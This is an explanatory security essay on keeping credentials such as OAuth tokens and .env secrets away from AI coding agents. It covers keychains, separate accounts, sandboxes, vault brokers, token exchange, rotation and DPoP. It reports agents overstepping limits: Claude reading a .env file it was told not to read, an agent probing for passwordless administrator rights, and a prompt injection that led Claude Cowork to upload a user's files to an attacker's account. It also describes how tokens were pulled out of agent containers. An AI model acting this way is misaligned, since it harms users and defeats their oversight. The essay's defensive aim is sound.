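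### What the keychain still prevents

Supporters of the keychain can accept all of this and still reply that most exposures don't involve a determined attempt to read a credential. *Claude code can consume, transmit, and compromise your .env files* (eve.gd, 2026) describes a typical case. The writer's colleague had a file of standing instructions telling Claude never to read his `.env` file, a plaintext file where developers keep passwords and keys for local testing. Claude read it anyway and sent the contents to Anthropic's servers as part of its context.

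Such an instruction is only text in the context, and the harness does not enforce it. If the file had contained the name of a keychain item instead of the secret, reading it would have disclosed only the name. Agents constantly open files to find their way around a project, but they have much less reason to query a credential store.

That reply works well for accidental reads but poorly for Polencic's agent, which was trying to get a working credential. The benefit also shrinks if a start-up script fetches the secret from the keychain and puts it in an environment variable for the whole session. AGNTCY's *Security Notes*, which document SHADI, an open-source system for storing agents' secrets, class this method as explicit disclosure to the process that receives the variable. If that process is the agent, the keychain protects the secret on disk, but the agent still receives it at launch.

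### Giving the agent its own account

The second premise is the easiest to change, since an agent doesn't have to run under its user's account. The blog post *Sandbox Coding Agents with a Separate User Account* (2026) describes moving Claude Code and other harnesses to a separate account. The agents start with no access to the blogger's files or credentials, and the blogger grants access, mostly read-only, as they need it. With this setup, the blogger is comfortable running Claude Code in a mode that skips its permission prompts.

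A keychain protects tokens much better when the agent runs outside the user's account, even on Windows and GNOME. Their stores do little to separate programs within one account, but they were built to separate one account from another.

However, a separate account protects the user's tokens only if the agent cannot reach them from that account. The blogger has seen the agent check on "numerous occasions" whether it could run commands as administrator without a password. If it had been able to, the separate account would have given little protection, because an administrator can generally read other users' files. The agent's account should therefore have no administrator rights. A separate account also does not protect files that every account can read. Trail of Bits found that Claude Desktop's configuration file, which contained keys, was readable by every account on a Mac.

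Running an agent in a separate account causes considerable inconvenience on a Mac. *Sandboxing all the way down* describes the obstacles met in building sandvault, a tool that runs agents in a separate macOS account with a sandbox on top. macOS ties windows to the user who owns the login session, so an agent in another account can't open graphical applications, including the iPhone simulator and ordinary browsers that developers need for testing. Sandvault works around this by running them in the user's session and connecting the agent over the network. The browser starts with a blank profile, so the agent doesn't get access to the user's logged-in websites. Apple's build tools also failed because they start their own sandboxes, and macOS doesn't allow one sandbox inside another. The developer says sandvault now handles this too, but anyone setting up a second account by hand would have to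 solve it again.

Polencic's complaint that no mainstream operating system separates an agent from its user now applies less to Windows. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a feature that gives each agent a Windows account with its own permissions. An administrator has to turn it on. The agent can then request access to six folders in the user's profile, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop, and newer preview builds prompt the user first. Claude Code's credentials file on Windows is elsewhere in the profile, but an `.env` file in a project under Documents is in a folder the agent can request.

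Microsoft followed this with Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which let developers declare what an agent may reach and have Windows enforce it. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two kinds of isolation that were due for early release. Session isolation runs the agent under a distinct user account, with its own desktop and clipboard. Process isolation is lighter, staying within the user's environment and restricting which files and network addresses a process can reach. Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents because developers need quick responses, and GitHub Copilot CLI has adopted it. The recommended option for the agents most likely to have a shell therefore doesn't give them a separate account. A developer who relies on it should test whether the container also blocks requests to Credential Manager, since these don't involve opening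 a file.

In June 2026, MXC was still a preview, and Visual Studio Magazine's *At Build 2026 Microsoft Sets Up Windows as an OS for AI* (2026) noted a warning in its repository against treating any of MXC's profiles as a security boundary yet. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that it was generally available by October. The announcement, Windows Blogs' *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives an example much like Polencic's experience. A coding agent asked to update a website finds that the fastest way is to change the production server's configuration, which its developer never meant to allow. "An agent cannot be its own security authority," the post argues, and MXC keeps the policy where the agent can't edit it.

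### Blocking the keychain with a sandbox

A sandbox leaves the agent in the user's account but removes some of the account's permissions from the commands the agent runs. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for macOS, Linux and Windows Subsystem for Linux, but not for Windows itself, according to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing*. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the restrictions, so a command can't get around them no matter how it is written.

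Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes how a sandbox restricts an agent's commands. On Linux, a command that tries to open a blocked credentials file gets a "file not found" error, because the sandbox leaves the file out of the command's view of the disk. On macOS, the kernel checks each operation against a profile. A network filter allows connections only to approved hosts, which makes it harder to send a token out if the agent finds one.

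Hiding files is not enough to block access to a Linux keyring, because programs reach it through the D-Bus socket. This is normally a Unix socket, which connects programs on the same machine. Claude Code's Linux sandbox can block Unix sockets, which cuts off access to the keyring but also breaks a good deal of ordinary work. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* reports that signed Git commits fail under this restriction, even when the sandbox allows access to the signing program's folders, because Git has to reach that program through a socket. Commands that use the SSH agent, which holds a developer's login keys for remote machines, fail for the same reason.

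The macOS sandbox can allow one named socket, but on Linux the only setting that lifts the filter allows every socket. A developer who changes it to get signed commits working may also restore the agent's access to the keyring. Apache Magpie's alternatives are to run only the command that needs the socket outside the sandbox, or to run it outside the agent's session. The second is safer for a signature, which a person can easily add at the end.

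Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the tool that reads files, which follows separate permission rules that the harness itself checks. A path blocked in the sandbox therefore needs a matching rule to block that tool as well. Anthropic warns that local MCP servers and various helper commands run with the user's full access.

Because of that last exception, a local MCP server for Gmail, running outside the sandbox, can read its token from the keychain while the agent's shell can't. This is the separation Polencic wanted, and it holds as long as the sandbox blocks the keychain and the agent can't edit the server's code or settings. Anthropic advises anyone who wants everything behind one boundary to run Claude Code itself in a container or virtual machine. That protects the rest of the laptop better, but it puts the server and its token back inside the same boundary as the agent,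 unless the server runs somewhere else.

### The tokens an agent needs for its task

Separate accounts and sandboxes work best for credentials that the agent doesn't need. A token it does need has to be somewhere the agent can use it. If that is a file or keychain in the agent's own account, the original argument applies again, because the agent is running as the user that owns the file or keychain.

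One response is to limit what that token can do. In micahflee's *Sandboxing coding agents*, the agent runs in a Docker sandbox without the author's SSH key and gets its own GitHub token. The token can read and write issues and pull requests, but can only read the results of automated builds. The agent could still misuse the token within those limits. Gmail's scopes offer less control. Even if the developer who wants her agent to search for crash reports runs it under another operating-system account, she may still have to give it a token that grants access to all her mail.

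SHADI delivers the secret to a particular tool instead of to the agent that starts it. When the agent asks to run the tool, SHADI checks the program's identity, optionally including a hash of its contents so that an altered copy fails, and then hands the secret to that program once. The agent never receives the secret as a variable or in any other form it could reuse. Delivery rules can keep a secret from the wrong process, but AGNTCY warns that if a model controls the intended process, injected text may still cause it to send the secret out. AGNTCY therefore recommends that programs run by a model rarely receive raw secrets.

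The scheme depends on the sandbox around it. On Linux, SHADI's default store is an encrypted file with its password in a second file, and any process that can read both can decrypt every secret in the store. The sandbox always grants access to the folder where the user starts it, and it can't exclude individual files from that folder. Starting the sandbox from the home directory therefore exposes the default keyring file, and an agent that can also read the password file can decrypt the secrets. Polencic eventually moved his tokens off the machine and put them behind a remote proxy.

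## The case for a broker that holds the token outside the agent

A broker, such as Polencic's remote proxy, keeps the real token and adds it to the agent's requests. The agent's code can't leak a token that is on another machine or behind a boundary the code can't cross, even if the agent reads a malicious email, runs a careless command or does more than it was asked.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes this approach in a fleet of healthcare AI agents. An audit had found credentials in shell start-up files, in configuration files that every account could read, and in `.env` files. The fix was to run a proxy in a second container beside each agent and keep all the keys there. The agent sends its request to a local address, and the proxy adds the right key, forwards the request and returns the reply. An attacker who takes over the agent can still misuse the proxy but can't steal the keys.

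Brokers differ in what the agent holds instead of the token. Suppose the developer moves her crash-report agent to a hosted service, where it searches her mail, pushes a fix to her repository and opens an issue about the crash. Each of these requests can go through a different kind of broker.

### Why Anthropic moved tokens out of the sandbox

Managed Agents, which Anthropic released as a public beta in April 2026, runs agents on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the first version kept the harness, the session record, the credentials and the code that Claude wrote in one container. An attacker could steal the tokens just by using a prompt injection to make Claude read its own environment. The attacker could then use the tokens to start new sessions without the original restrictions and assign work to those sessions.

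Anthropic considered narrower tokens but decided not to rely on them, because narrowing a token's scope means guessing what Claude can't do with limited access, and such guesses go out of date as models improve. This had already happened in the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context filled, so Anthropic added a workaround. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had this habit, so the workaround became useless.

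Scopes alone are not enough, because a model with a token that can only read issues may still find a password that somebody pasted into one. The model could find the same password through a proxy that adds the token to its requests, so a narrow scope is still worth having after the token has moved out of the agent.

The redesign was meant to improve reliability and speed as well as security. A crash in the old container lost the whole session, and every session had to wait for a container to start even if it never ran code. Anthropic now runs the harness outside the container and starts the container only when Claude needs it. The median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60%.

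### A token tied to a repository

For Git, Anthropic ties the token to a repository when it sets up the sandbox. The developer's fix reaches GitHub as follows:

1. Before the session starts, she supplies the repository's address and a GitHub token that can write to it.
2. The service uses the token to clone the repository into the sandbox, and sets up the clone's remote, which is the address Git uses to pull and push.
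3. Claude edits the code and runs an ordinary push command that contains no token.
4. The push arrives at GitHub with the token attached, and GitHub accepts it.

Whether the agent can read the token depends on where the token is added to the request in step 4. *Scaling Managed Agents* says that Anthropic wires the token into the local remote, so that the agent can push and pull without handling it. The simplest way to do that is to put the token in the remote's URL, which Git stores in a plaintext file inside the repository. Any command in the sandbox could then read it. hi120ki, in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, describes the token as embedded in the remote, yet concludes that code in the sandbox has no way to access credentials. With an ordinary Git remote, those two statements can't both be true.

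*Managed Agents*, a reference guide that appears to be Anthropic's but comes from a third-party copy, states that the token never enters the container. Pushes and pulls go through a Git proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after the request has left the sandbox. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (June 2026) also describes keeping GitHub tokens in a separate vault. Claude Code's cloud sessions, a related product, use the same arrangement, and Anthropic says the virtual machine there has only a short-lived credential for the session.

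The sandbox probably can't read the Git token in the current service, but the evidence for this is Anthropic's own description. Its setup page, *Accessing GitHub*, says that the API never returns the token but doesn't say where the token is. Pluto Security, which examined the service from inside a sandbox in April 2026, doesn't report checking a Git remote. To check, a team can attach an empty test repository, using a token that gives access to nothing else, and look for the token in the clone's configuration file.

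The check is worth making because BeyondTrust's Phantom Labs has already used manipulated branch names to take GitHub tokens from coding agents' containers, according to Expert Insights' *AI Coding Agents Can Be Tricked Into Leaking Your GitHub Tokens* (2026).

A Git proxy can also inspect what it forwards. Anthropic's post on sandboxing for Claude Code describes a proxy that lets a session push only to its configured branch. The current documentation for cloud sessions describes a looser rule, under which the proxy rejects branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch. GitHub's protection rules then decide which branches the session may update. If the developer can bypass those rules, so can the session, and an administrator who connects her own account may be giving the agent more access than she expects.

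Google also limits tokens to specific resources, but leaves them in the sandbox. According to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*, an agent with attached storage receives a token that grants access only to the directories in its configuration. Code in the sandbox could presumably leak that token, but anyone who obtained it could access only those directories.

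### A vault behind an MCP proxy

Anthropic keeps OAuth tokens for MCP servers in a vault. When the agent searches the developer's mail, the request goes through these steps:

1. The developer has already approved access to her mail. Her application stores the access token and refresh token in a vault, filed under the address of the Gmail MCP server.
2. The application names that vault when it starts the session.
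3. Claude outputs a request to search for crash reports. The request goes to a proxy, together with a token that identifies the session.
4. The proxy finds the credential filed under that server's address, adds it and calls the server.
5. The messages come back and enter Claude's context.

Anthropic says that even the harness never has the credential. The proxy side also handles renewal, so an agent can work overnight without anybody approving it. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that the service gets a new access token when the old one expires, and that it looks up credentials again periodically so that a change or deletion takes effect in running sessions.

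Pluto Security called the vault the platform's strongest security property, since injected text can't extract a secret the agent doesn't hold. But it confirmed that the agent could see environment variables, mounted files and its system prompt, so the vault doesn't protect a token that a developer pastes into any of these. hi120ki points out that the vault also can't narrow a token's scopes. If a Slack token can both read channels and post messages, a developer who wants to prevent posting has to request a narrower token from Slack or block the posting tool in the agent's settings.

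### A placeholder that the proxy replaces

Many programs don't use MCP. GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, looks for a token on the machine and won't work without one, so a broker can let it find a fake. Schmid (2026), in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, shows how to do this with Google's Gemini agents. When the agent opens an issue about the crash, this happens:

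1. The agent puts a dummy token in the environment variable that `gh` reads, and `gh` accepts it.
2. `gh` builds a request to GitHub with the dummy token in the authorization header.
3. A proxy outside the sandbox intercepts the request and replaces the dummy with the real token.
4. GitHub creates the issue and replies.

OpenAI offers the same design, and Anthropic added it to its vaults after launch. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* presents it as a way to use command-line tools without putting keys in prompts or code.

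The proxy has to decrypt a request before it can replace anything in it. Pluto Security found that Anthropic's outbound proxy ends each encrypted connection and starts a new one with its own certificate. Whoever runs such a proxy can see everything that passes through it, including any token a developer has hard-coded.

Some programs won't work with a placeholder. Anthropic warns that a program may reject one that has the wrong format. Others, such as clients for Amazon's cloud, use the secret to sign each request, and signing with the placeholder would produce the wrong signature.

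Replacement also works only on outgoing requests. If a program exchanges its stored secret for a session token, as is common in OAuth, the new token arrives in the sandbox unprotected. Anthropic tells developers to perform the exchange themselves and put the resulting token in the vault.

The proxy should replace the placeholder only in the header where the service expects it. Request bodies often contain text the agent has been working with, so if injected instructions got the agent to write the placeholder into a public issue, a proxy that also replaced placeholders in bodies would publish the real token. Anthropic recommends header-only replacement for most services, but if a developer omits the setting, placeholders are replaced in both headers and bodies.

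### A vault reached by token exchange

The designs so far all identify the session. In a company, the service at the other end may also need to know which employee a request is for, and which agent made it. RFC 8693, an OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, provides for this. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) sets out the exchange, and *AI Identity* (2026) describes the kind of vault that can stand behind it. Together they would handle the mail search like this:

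1. The developer signs in through her company. The agent gets a token that identifies her, issued for the agent's own application.
2. The agent sends this token to the company's authorization server and asks for one that the gateway in front of the vault will accept.
3. The server checks the token and issues a new one, signed, which names the developer as the user and the agent as the party acting for her.
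4. The agent presents the new token to the gateway, along with a reference to the Gmail credential.
5. The vault looks up the credential. It then either calls Gmail itself or gives the agent a short-lived token for that one call.

The vault acts more fully as a broker if it makes the Gmail call itself in step 5, because the agent then never has a Gmail token. If it returns an access token instead, injected text might get the agent to leak it, although the refresh token is still safe and the stolen access token soon expires.

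Exchanging the developer's token creates a clear record of who did what. If an agent reuses the developer's token, its requests look like the developer's. With an exchanged token, the gateway's log can show both the developer and the agent, and if one agent passes the task to another, each exchange adds a level to the record.

This approach is more complicated to run. *HDP* (2026), which proposes a separate record of delegation, notes that every exchange needs a reachable authorization server. According to the gateway paper, the most common configuration mistake is in step 3, where the server should check that the incoming token was meant for the agent's application. People often set the server to look for the gateway's name instead, but the token doesn't carry that name until after the exchange.

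The methods above don't fit website logins well, because many sites have no API and expect a password typed into a page. 1Password for Agents, which appeared in October 2026, extends the broker idea to these logins. After login, the browser holds a session cookie, which usually works for anyone who copies it, much like a bearer token. A broker for website logins therefore has to keep the agent's code away from the browser's cookies as well as the password.

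### What a broker has to enforce

A broker should tie each token to a fixed destination, as Grafana's gcx does, so that injected text can't cause the token to be sent to an attacker's server. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system that runs agents in small virtual machines, adds a credential only for exact hosts and only in one header. It blocks the placeholder and the real value anywhere else in the traffic it can read. Anthropic's vault fixes both the MCP server's address and the address that receives the refresh token, and nobody can edit either afterwards. For placeholders, the vault lets developers choose "unrestricted" hosts, though Anthropic strongly recommends listing the allowed hosts.

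An approved destination can still be dangerous. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack on Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, whose proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own API. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, which the proxy allowed because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. A broker similarly needs to restrict which credentials a request can carry, as well as where it can go.

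Even if a broker is set to send a token only to a fixed address, the server there can reply with a redirect to another address, which many programs follow automatically. The broker should refuse to follow redirects with the token attached, because the server could otherwise direct the token anywhere. Some services do need a second address. For example, a private registry of container images may send clients to another host to authenticate. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that sends the stored credential to that second host only if the user has approved the exact host and path.

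A service may also return the token in an error message that repeats the headers it received, and the broker would pass that message into the agent's context. Brokers should therefore strip authorization headers from their logs and mask tokens in replies. For secrets that users define, Docker's proxy looks for the original value and three encoded forms of it. Docker acknowledges that this can't catch everything. The proxy doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, and it would miss a secret that a service had split between two fields.

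The sandbox should also have no cloud identity of its own. Any program running on a machine in one of the large clouds can usually request credentials from a fixed internal address, called the metadata endpoint. An agent that could reach it might get access to the company's cloud account without using the vault. Pluto Security queried the endpoint from Anthropic's sandbox and got no reply.

Finally, the agent must not be able to change the broker. Docker can fetch a secret by running a helper command on the user's machine. Docker advises keeping the helper, and everything it loads, outside any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise the agent could edit the helper, and the broker would run the agent's code outside the sandbox.

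### Kenney and colleagues' test of a vault

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested several of these rules on Corvic Security Vault, a working system made by Corvic AI, where all five authors work. Code in the vault's sandbox names a connector, a stored record of a service's address and credentials. The vault adds the credentials to requests for that address.

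On 27 September 2026, the authors ran two experiments from inside the sandbox, each with one connector. They fixed the expected result of every probe in advance.

The GitHub experiment included a positive control, a request that should succeed. The code asked GitHub which user it was logged in as without supplying a credential, and GitHub returned an authenticated identity, so the vault was adding the token. The negative controls were requests to services that should not receive the token. Echo services, which send back whatever headers they get, returned no authorization header, and OpenAI's API responded that the request had no authentication. A test like this needs both controls because a sandbox with no network connection would also leak no tokens.

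The other experiment used FRED, a source of economic data, and involved a more thorough search of the sandbox. None of the 20 environment variables looked like a secret. The 12 usual places for credential files were empty, and the metadata endpoints of Amazon's and Google's clouds timed out after six seconds. Three echo services and two unrelated APIs received no credential.

All 16 probes in the two experiments gave the expected security result, but the FRED connector didn't work. Its settings made the vault put the key in a header, but FRED requires the key in the request's address, so it returned a missing-key error. Working connectors were scored separately from security, so this failure isn't counted in the 16 results. The paper reasonably concludes that storing a credential centrally doesn't ensure that it is configured correctly.

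The failure also weakens part of the security evidence, which the paper doesn't mention. No FRED request succeeded, so the results don't confirm that the vault ever sent the FRED key. The key's absence from other addresses is therefore less reassuring than the same result for GitHub, where the token did work.

The paper also scores eight threats with and without a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The scores are the authors' judgments and don't come from the experiments.

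| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong destination | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

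Excessive permissions and prompt injection have the highest remaining scores. The paper says these two also improve least, but this doesn't match its numbers, since misconfiguration falls by only 3 points and prompt injection by 13. Its explanation for the high remaining scores does hold up. A vault doesn't remove a token's write access, and an injected instruction can misuse a connector without seeing its secret.

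They didn't test several things that matter a good deal for OAuth, including redirects, capture of tokens during renewal, MCP session state, browser tools, and an attacker who controls an approved destination. They also didn't examine how the vault encrypts its contents or separates one customer from another. They ran no repeated trials and no standard prompt-injection benchmark, and they suggest running the benchmark as the most valuable next step.

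I trust the individual results, since each one is a status code or a count. But the vendor's employees chose the 16 probes, which can show only that the separation worked in the cases they tried. The study also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much safer the vault is than, for example, a keychain blocked by a sandbox.

### Many tokens in one place

A vault that serves a whole company is a better target than any one laptop, because a break-in could expose everyone's tokens, while an infostealer on the developer's laptop gets only hers. Kenney and colleagues recount that in June 2024 the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to the secrets that customers had stored for their hosted applications, and advised them to replace their credentials.

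If a vault's access rules are loose, someone can misuse a token without breaking in. In Managed Agents, everyone with API access to a workspace can use all the vaults in it. In an example from hi120ki's review, Alice and Bob each store a token for Notion, a note-taking service. If Bob starts a session and specifies Alice's vault instead of his own, his agent can read and change her notes, even though he never sees her token and the broker is working as designed.

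The workspace's API key is therefore worth protecting as carefully as all the tokens behind it. hi120ki's solution lets only administrators use Anthropic's console and gives everyone else a separate page where they can connect their own accounts. The system identifies each user at sign-in and selects their vault. hi120ki published an open-source version because Managed Agents had no such control built in.

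A vault has advantages that partly make up for the risk. A company can delete a credential in one place and have the change reach running sessions, instead of finding every copy on dozens of laptops. Anthropic encrypts vault credentials before storage and requires a signed request to retrieve them. For a company whose tokens are already in `.env` files on many machines, I think a well-run vault is the better choice. The case is weaker for one developer with a few tokens on a well-kept Mac. She would be trusting another company with her refresh tokens to keep them from her own agent, and she could get much of the benefit from a broker on her own machine.

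### Agents that work on a laptop

Coding agents often need things that exist only on the developer's machine, such as unfinished files, a test database or a phone simulator. An agent moved to a hosted service would lose access to these.

The broker can run on the laptop instead. Docker's product for running agents in local sandboxes keeps credentials in the operating system's keychain, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds them to requests for approved domains. The agent gets only a placeholder. Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets, describes a similar local setup. The agent in that setup can read most files, edit the project and run Git, but it can't open the login keychain or the usual credential files, or connect directly to the internet. Claude Cowork also leaves credentials in the laptop's keychain and gives its virtual machine a limited token for each session.

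The keychain protects tokens better in these designs than it does with an unsandboxed agent, because the sandbox stops the agent from requesting the tokens. Without the sandbox, a local broker adds little protection.

Local brokers also tend to have exceptions, which exist for practical reasons but are worth checking before trusting the boundary. Docker forwards the developer's SSH agent into the sandbox by default, although newer configurations have to request it. Code in the sandbox can't copy the developer's SSH keys but can use them to sign things. On a Linux machine with no keyring, Docker falls back to a file that only the owner can read. Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some had to reach databases on the laptop, and now treats them like any other software the user installs.

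Companies can also run the sandbox for Managed Agents themselves, close to their own systems, but they then take over some of the broker's work. Under Anthropic's *Security model*, the customer is responsible for controlling where the sandbox can connect, and a customer who wants placeholders has to run the proxy that replaces them.

A local broker could be even stricter about what it accepts. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes one that grants particular actions instead of adding a token to whatever request the agent composes. HTTP requests must fit a set form, and the broker carries out SSH operations itself. The paper describes a prototype and a planned evaluation but reports no results.

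### The session token is also a credential

An agent has to identify itself to the broker, and code in the sandbox may be able to read the credential it uses. Pluto Security found such a credential, a signed token for the outbound proxy, in the environment variables of Anthropic's sandbox, where any process could read it. The token also contained a list of the hosts that the sandbox could reach, which would show an attacker where data could be sent. The list included six hosts, belonging to Anthropic or its suppliers, that Pluto Security hadn't approved.

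This token is still much less useful to a thief than a Gmail refresh token. It expired four hours after it was issued and worked only with the proxy. When Pluto Security tried it from a different container, the proxy refused it, even though a field in the token suggested that the container check was off. Anthropic can revoke a Cowork session's token without affecting the user's own login.

A broker that serves several agents on one machine has to check which agent sent each request. In *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running coding agents, one sandbox could see the sockets that connected other agents to their proxies. Each sandbox therefore has to present its own random token. Otherwise, it could send requests as another agent and use that agent's credentials.

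Binding the session token to one sandbox keeps outsiders from using it. The agent inside is still allowed to use it, so if injected text prompts the agent to make a request, the broker will add the Gmail credential to that request too.

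## The case for tokens that are hard to use once stolen

A broker keeps a token away from the agent, but it still has to store the token and send it to the service with each request. Another view is that some copies will leak by a route nobody planned for, so a leaked token should be of little use. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, lists several such leaks, including Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read the memory of web servers. No keychain or sandbox on a developer's laptop could have protected a token that leaked that way. Tokens also leak from laptops. The identity company Okta found unexpired tokens for AI services in a batch of infostealer data, according to The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026).

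The protection here has to come mostly from the authorization server and the API. Five measures are available, and they stop different thieves.

### Short lifetimes and narrow scopes

Suppose an infostealer copies both of the developer's mail tokens at noon and sends them to a thief in another country. The developer's client received the one-hour access token at 11:40.

With plain bearer tokens, the thief can read her mail immediately. The access token expires at 12:40, but the thief can use the refresh token to get another. Her own client also keeps renewing normally, so she has no sign that anything is wrong. Removing the infostealer at 3:00 doesn't affect the thief's copies. If she revokes the grant at 5:00, the refresh token stops working, but an access token the thief obtained at 4:50 may work until 5:50, because many APIs check a token's signature and expiry time without checking with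 the authorization server whether it has been revoked.

A short lifetime therefore works best against someone who gets only an access token, perhaps from an old log or a saved session transcript. Arcade.dev, which sells software for connecting agents to services, puts the usual lifetime of an MCP access token at 15 minutes to an hour. With 15-minute tokens, the thief's copy would expire by 12:15 at the latest. The client would also have to renew four times as often as with one-hour tokens. Each renewal needs the refresh token, so it becomes harder to require a prompt every time that token is used.

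A narrow scope limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but not for how long. It therefore matters most for long-lived credentials, such as Anthropic's credential for scripts, which lasts a year and works only for requests to the model.

### Audience binding

An agent may connect to a dozen MCP servers and send each one an access token. If one of those servers is malicious or compromised, whoever controls it can try the token it received on the others.

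Audience binding prevents this by making each token valid for one service. A standard called Resource Indicators (RFC 8707) lets the client request such a token:

1. The client puts the address of the service it wants to use in a `resource` parameter. MCP clients must include this in both the sign-in request and the token request.
2. The authorization server issues a token with that service as its audience.
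3. The service checks that it is the token's audience, and rejects the token if it isn't.

Audience binding restricts each token to the service it was issued for, so if the developer's agent connects to a crash-tracking server, that server can't use the token it receives to read her mail through the mail server. But audience binding doesn't stop the thief who copied her mail tokens at noon, because the thief can send them to the mail server.

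All three steps have to work, and Fett and colleagues say that audience restriction has proved "prohibitively cumbersome" for many deployments. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, reports that much MCP software still omits both the parameter and the server's check, although the parameter has been mandatory since June 2025. An omission is easy to miss because every legitimate request still succeeds. A team can test for it by sending its server a valid token issued for a different service and confirming that the server rejects it.

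### Refresh-token rotation

With rotation, the authorization server replaces the refresh token at each renewal, cancels the old one and keeps a record of it. If somebody presents a cancelled token, two copies are probably in use, but the server can't determine which belongs to the thief. It therefore revokes the current refresh token as well, and the user has to sign in again. Hardt described this method, known as reuse detection, in the original OAuth 2.0 framework of 2012.

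What happens after the noon theft depends on who renews first:

- **The thief renews at 12:10.** The thief gets a new refresh token and an access token that lasts until 1:10. At 12:40, the developer's client presents the cancelled refresh token, and the server revokes the thief's new one. The thief may still be able to read mail until 1:10.
- **The developer's client renews at 12:40.** The thief's access token has now expired. When the thief tries the old refresh token at 12:50, the server revokes the client's new one, and the developer has to sign in again.
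- **The developer closes her laptop at 12:15 on a Friday.** The thief can keep renewing all weekend. The server detects the theft only when her client tries to renew on Monday morning.

So detection can take as long as the gap between the client's renewals. According to OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)*, Codex renews its ChatGPT login when the last renewal is more than about eight days old, or sooner if the service rejects a request. If a thief copies that login just after a renewal, a week could pass before Codex presents a cancelled token.

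Token rotation works against a thief who has copied a token and no longer has access to the laptop. It is much weaker while an infostealer is still running there, because the infostealer can copy each new token as it arrives.

### DPoP, field by field

A sender-constrained token is useless without a particular private key. The main standard for such tokens is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), published as RFC 9449 in 2023.

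The client generates a pair of keys and signs messages with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signatures. When the client exchanges its authorization code for tokens, it includes a short signed message called a proof, which contains the public key. The authorization server then binds the tokens to that key. If the API can read the access token, the server puts the key's thumbprint, a SHA-256 hash of the public key, in the token's `jkt` field. Otherwise, the API gets the thumbprint from the authorization server.

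From then on, the client sends the access token and a new proof with every request. The proof contains these fields:

| Field | Contents | Misuse it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| `jwk` | The client's public key | Signing with another key, since the API compares this key with the token's thumbprint |
| `htm` | The request's method, such as GET | Using a proof for reading a message to delete it |
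| `htu` | The address of the request, without search terms | Using the proof at another address |
| `iat` | The time the client created the proof | Using the proof long afterwards |
| `jti` | A unique identifier, usually random | Using the proof twice |
| `ath` | A SHA-256 hash of the access token | Using the proof with a different token |
| `nonce` | A recent value from the server, if the server requires one | Preparing proofs in advance |

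The thumbprint is essential. Without it, a thief could generate a new key pair and sign a perfectly valid proof.

With DPoP, the thief who has only the two tokens can't use either. Somebody who also intercepts a proof can only repeat that type of request at that address, during the seconds or minutes in which the API accepts the proof. An API that records each `jti` value can refuse a reused proof. Fett and colleagues note that this isn't always feasible, for example when several machines behind one address don't share their records.

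The proof doesn't cover the body of a request or its other headers, so DPoP still relies on TLS to prevent tampering in transit. The API also has to refuse a DPoP-bound token that arrives without a proof. An API that predates DPoP would probably ignore the thumbprint and accept the token as an ordinary bearer token.

An authorization server can also bind only the refresh token, so it can adopt DPoP before the APIs do. The table compares the results of the noon theft, assuming the thief has the tokens but not the key and the infostealer is gone.

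| Protection | Copied access token | Copied refresh token |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bearer tokens | Works until 12:40 | Works until it expires or the developer revokes it |
| Rotation with reuse detection | Works until 12:40 | Can be renewed until the developer's client next tries to renew |
| DPoP on the refresh token only | Works until 12:40 | Useless |
| DPoP on both tokens | Useless | Useless |

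### What a hardware key can and cannot stop

If the client keeps its private key in a file beside the tokens, the infostealer can take them all, and the thief can then sign proofs on any machine. A client that uses DPoP therefore still needs secure local storage. But a key is easier to protect than a token, because the client has to send the token with every request, while the key never needs to leave the machine.

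A security chip, such as the TPM in most Windows laptops or the Secure Enclave in a Mac, can generate the key and prevent its export. A program sends data to the chip and gets back a signature. An infostealer can't copy a key held this way, so the tokens it sends to another machine don't work there.

However, the chip can't determine what a signature will be used for. Malware running under the developer's account may be able to request one as her mail client does. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run code in the client can create new proofs as long as the client is online, and can use them from the victim's device or another one. An agent with shell access may also be able to create proofs if it runs under the developer's account and can reach the key. An agent that follows instructions in a malicious email doesn't need access to the key, because the mail tool signs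 its requests as usual.

Such malware could also prepare proofs with future dates for later use. A nonce prevents this because the client can't predict future values. Without nonces, the `ath` field still limits the attack, since nobody can make a proof for an access token that doesn't exist yet. Services that don't use nonces should therefore keep access tokens short-lived.

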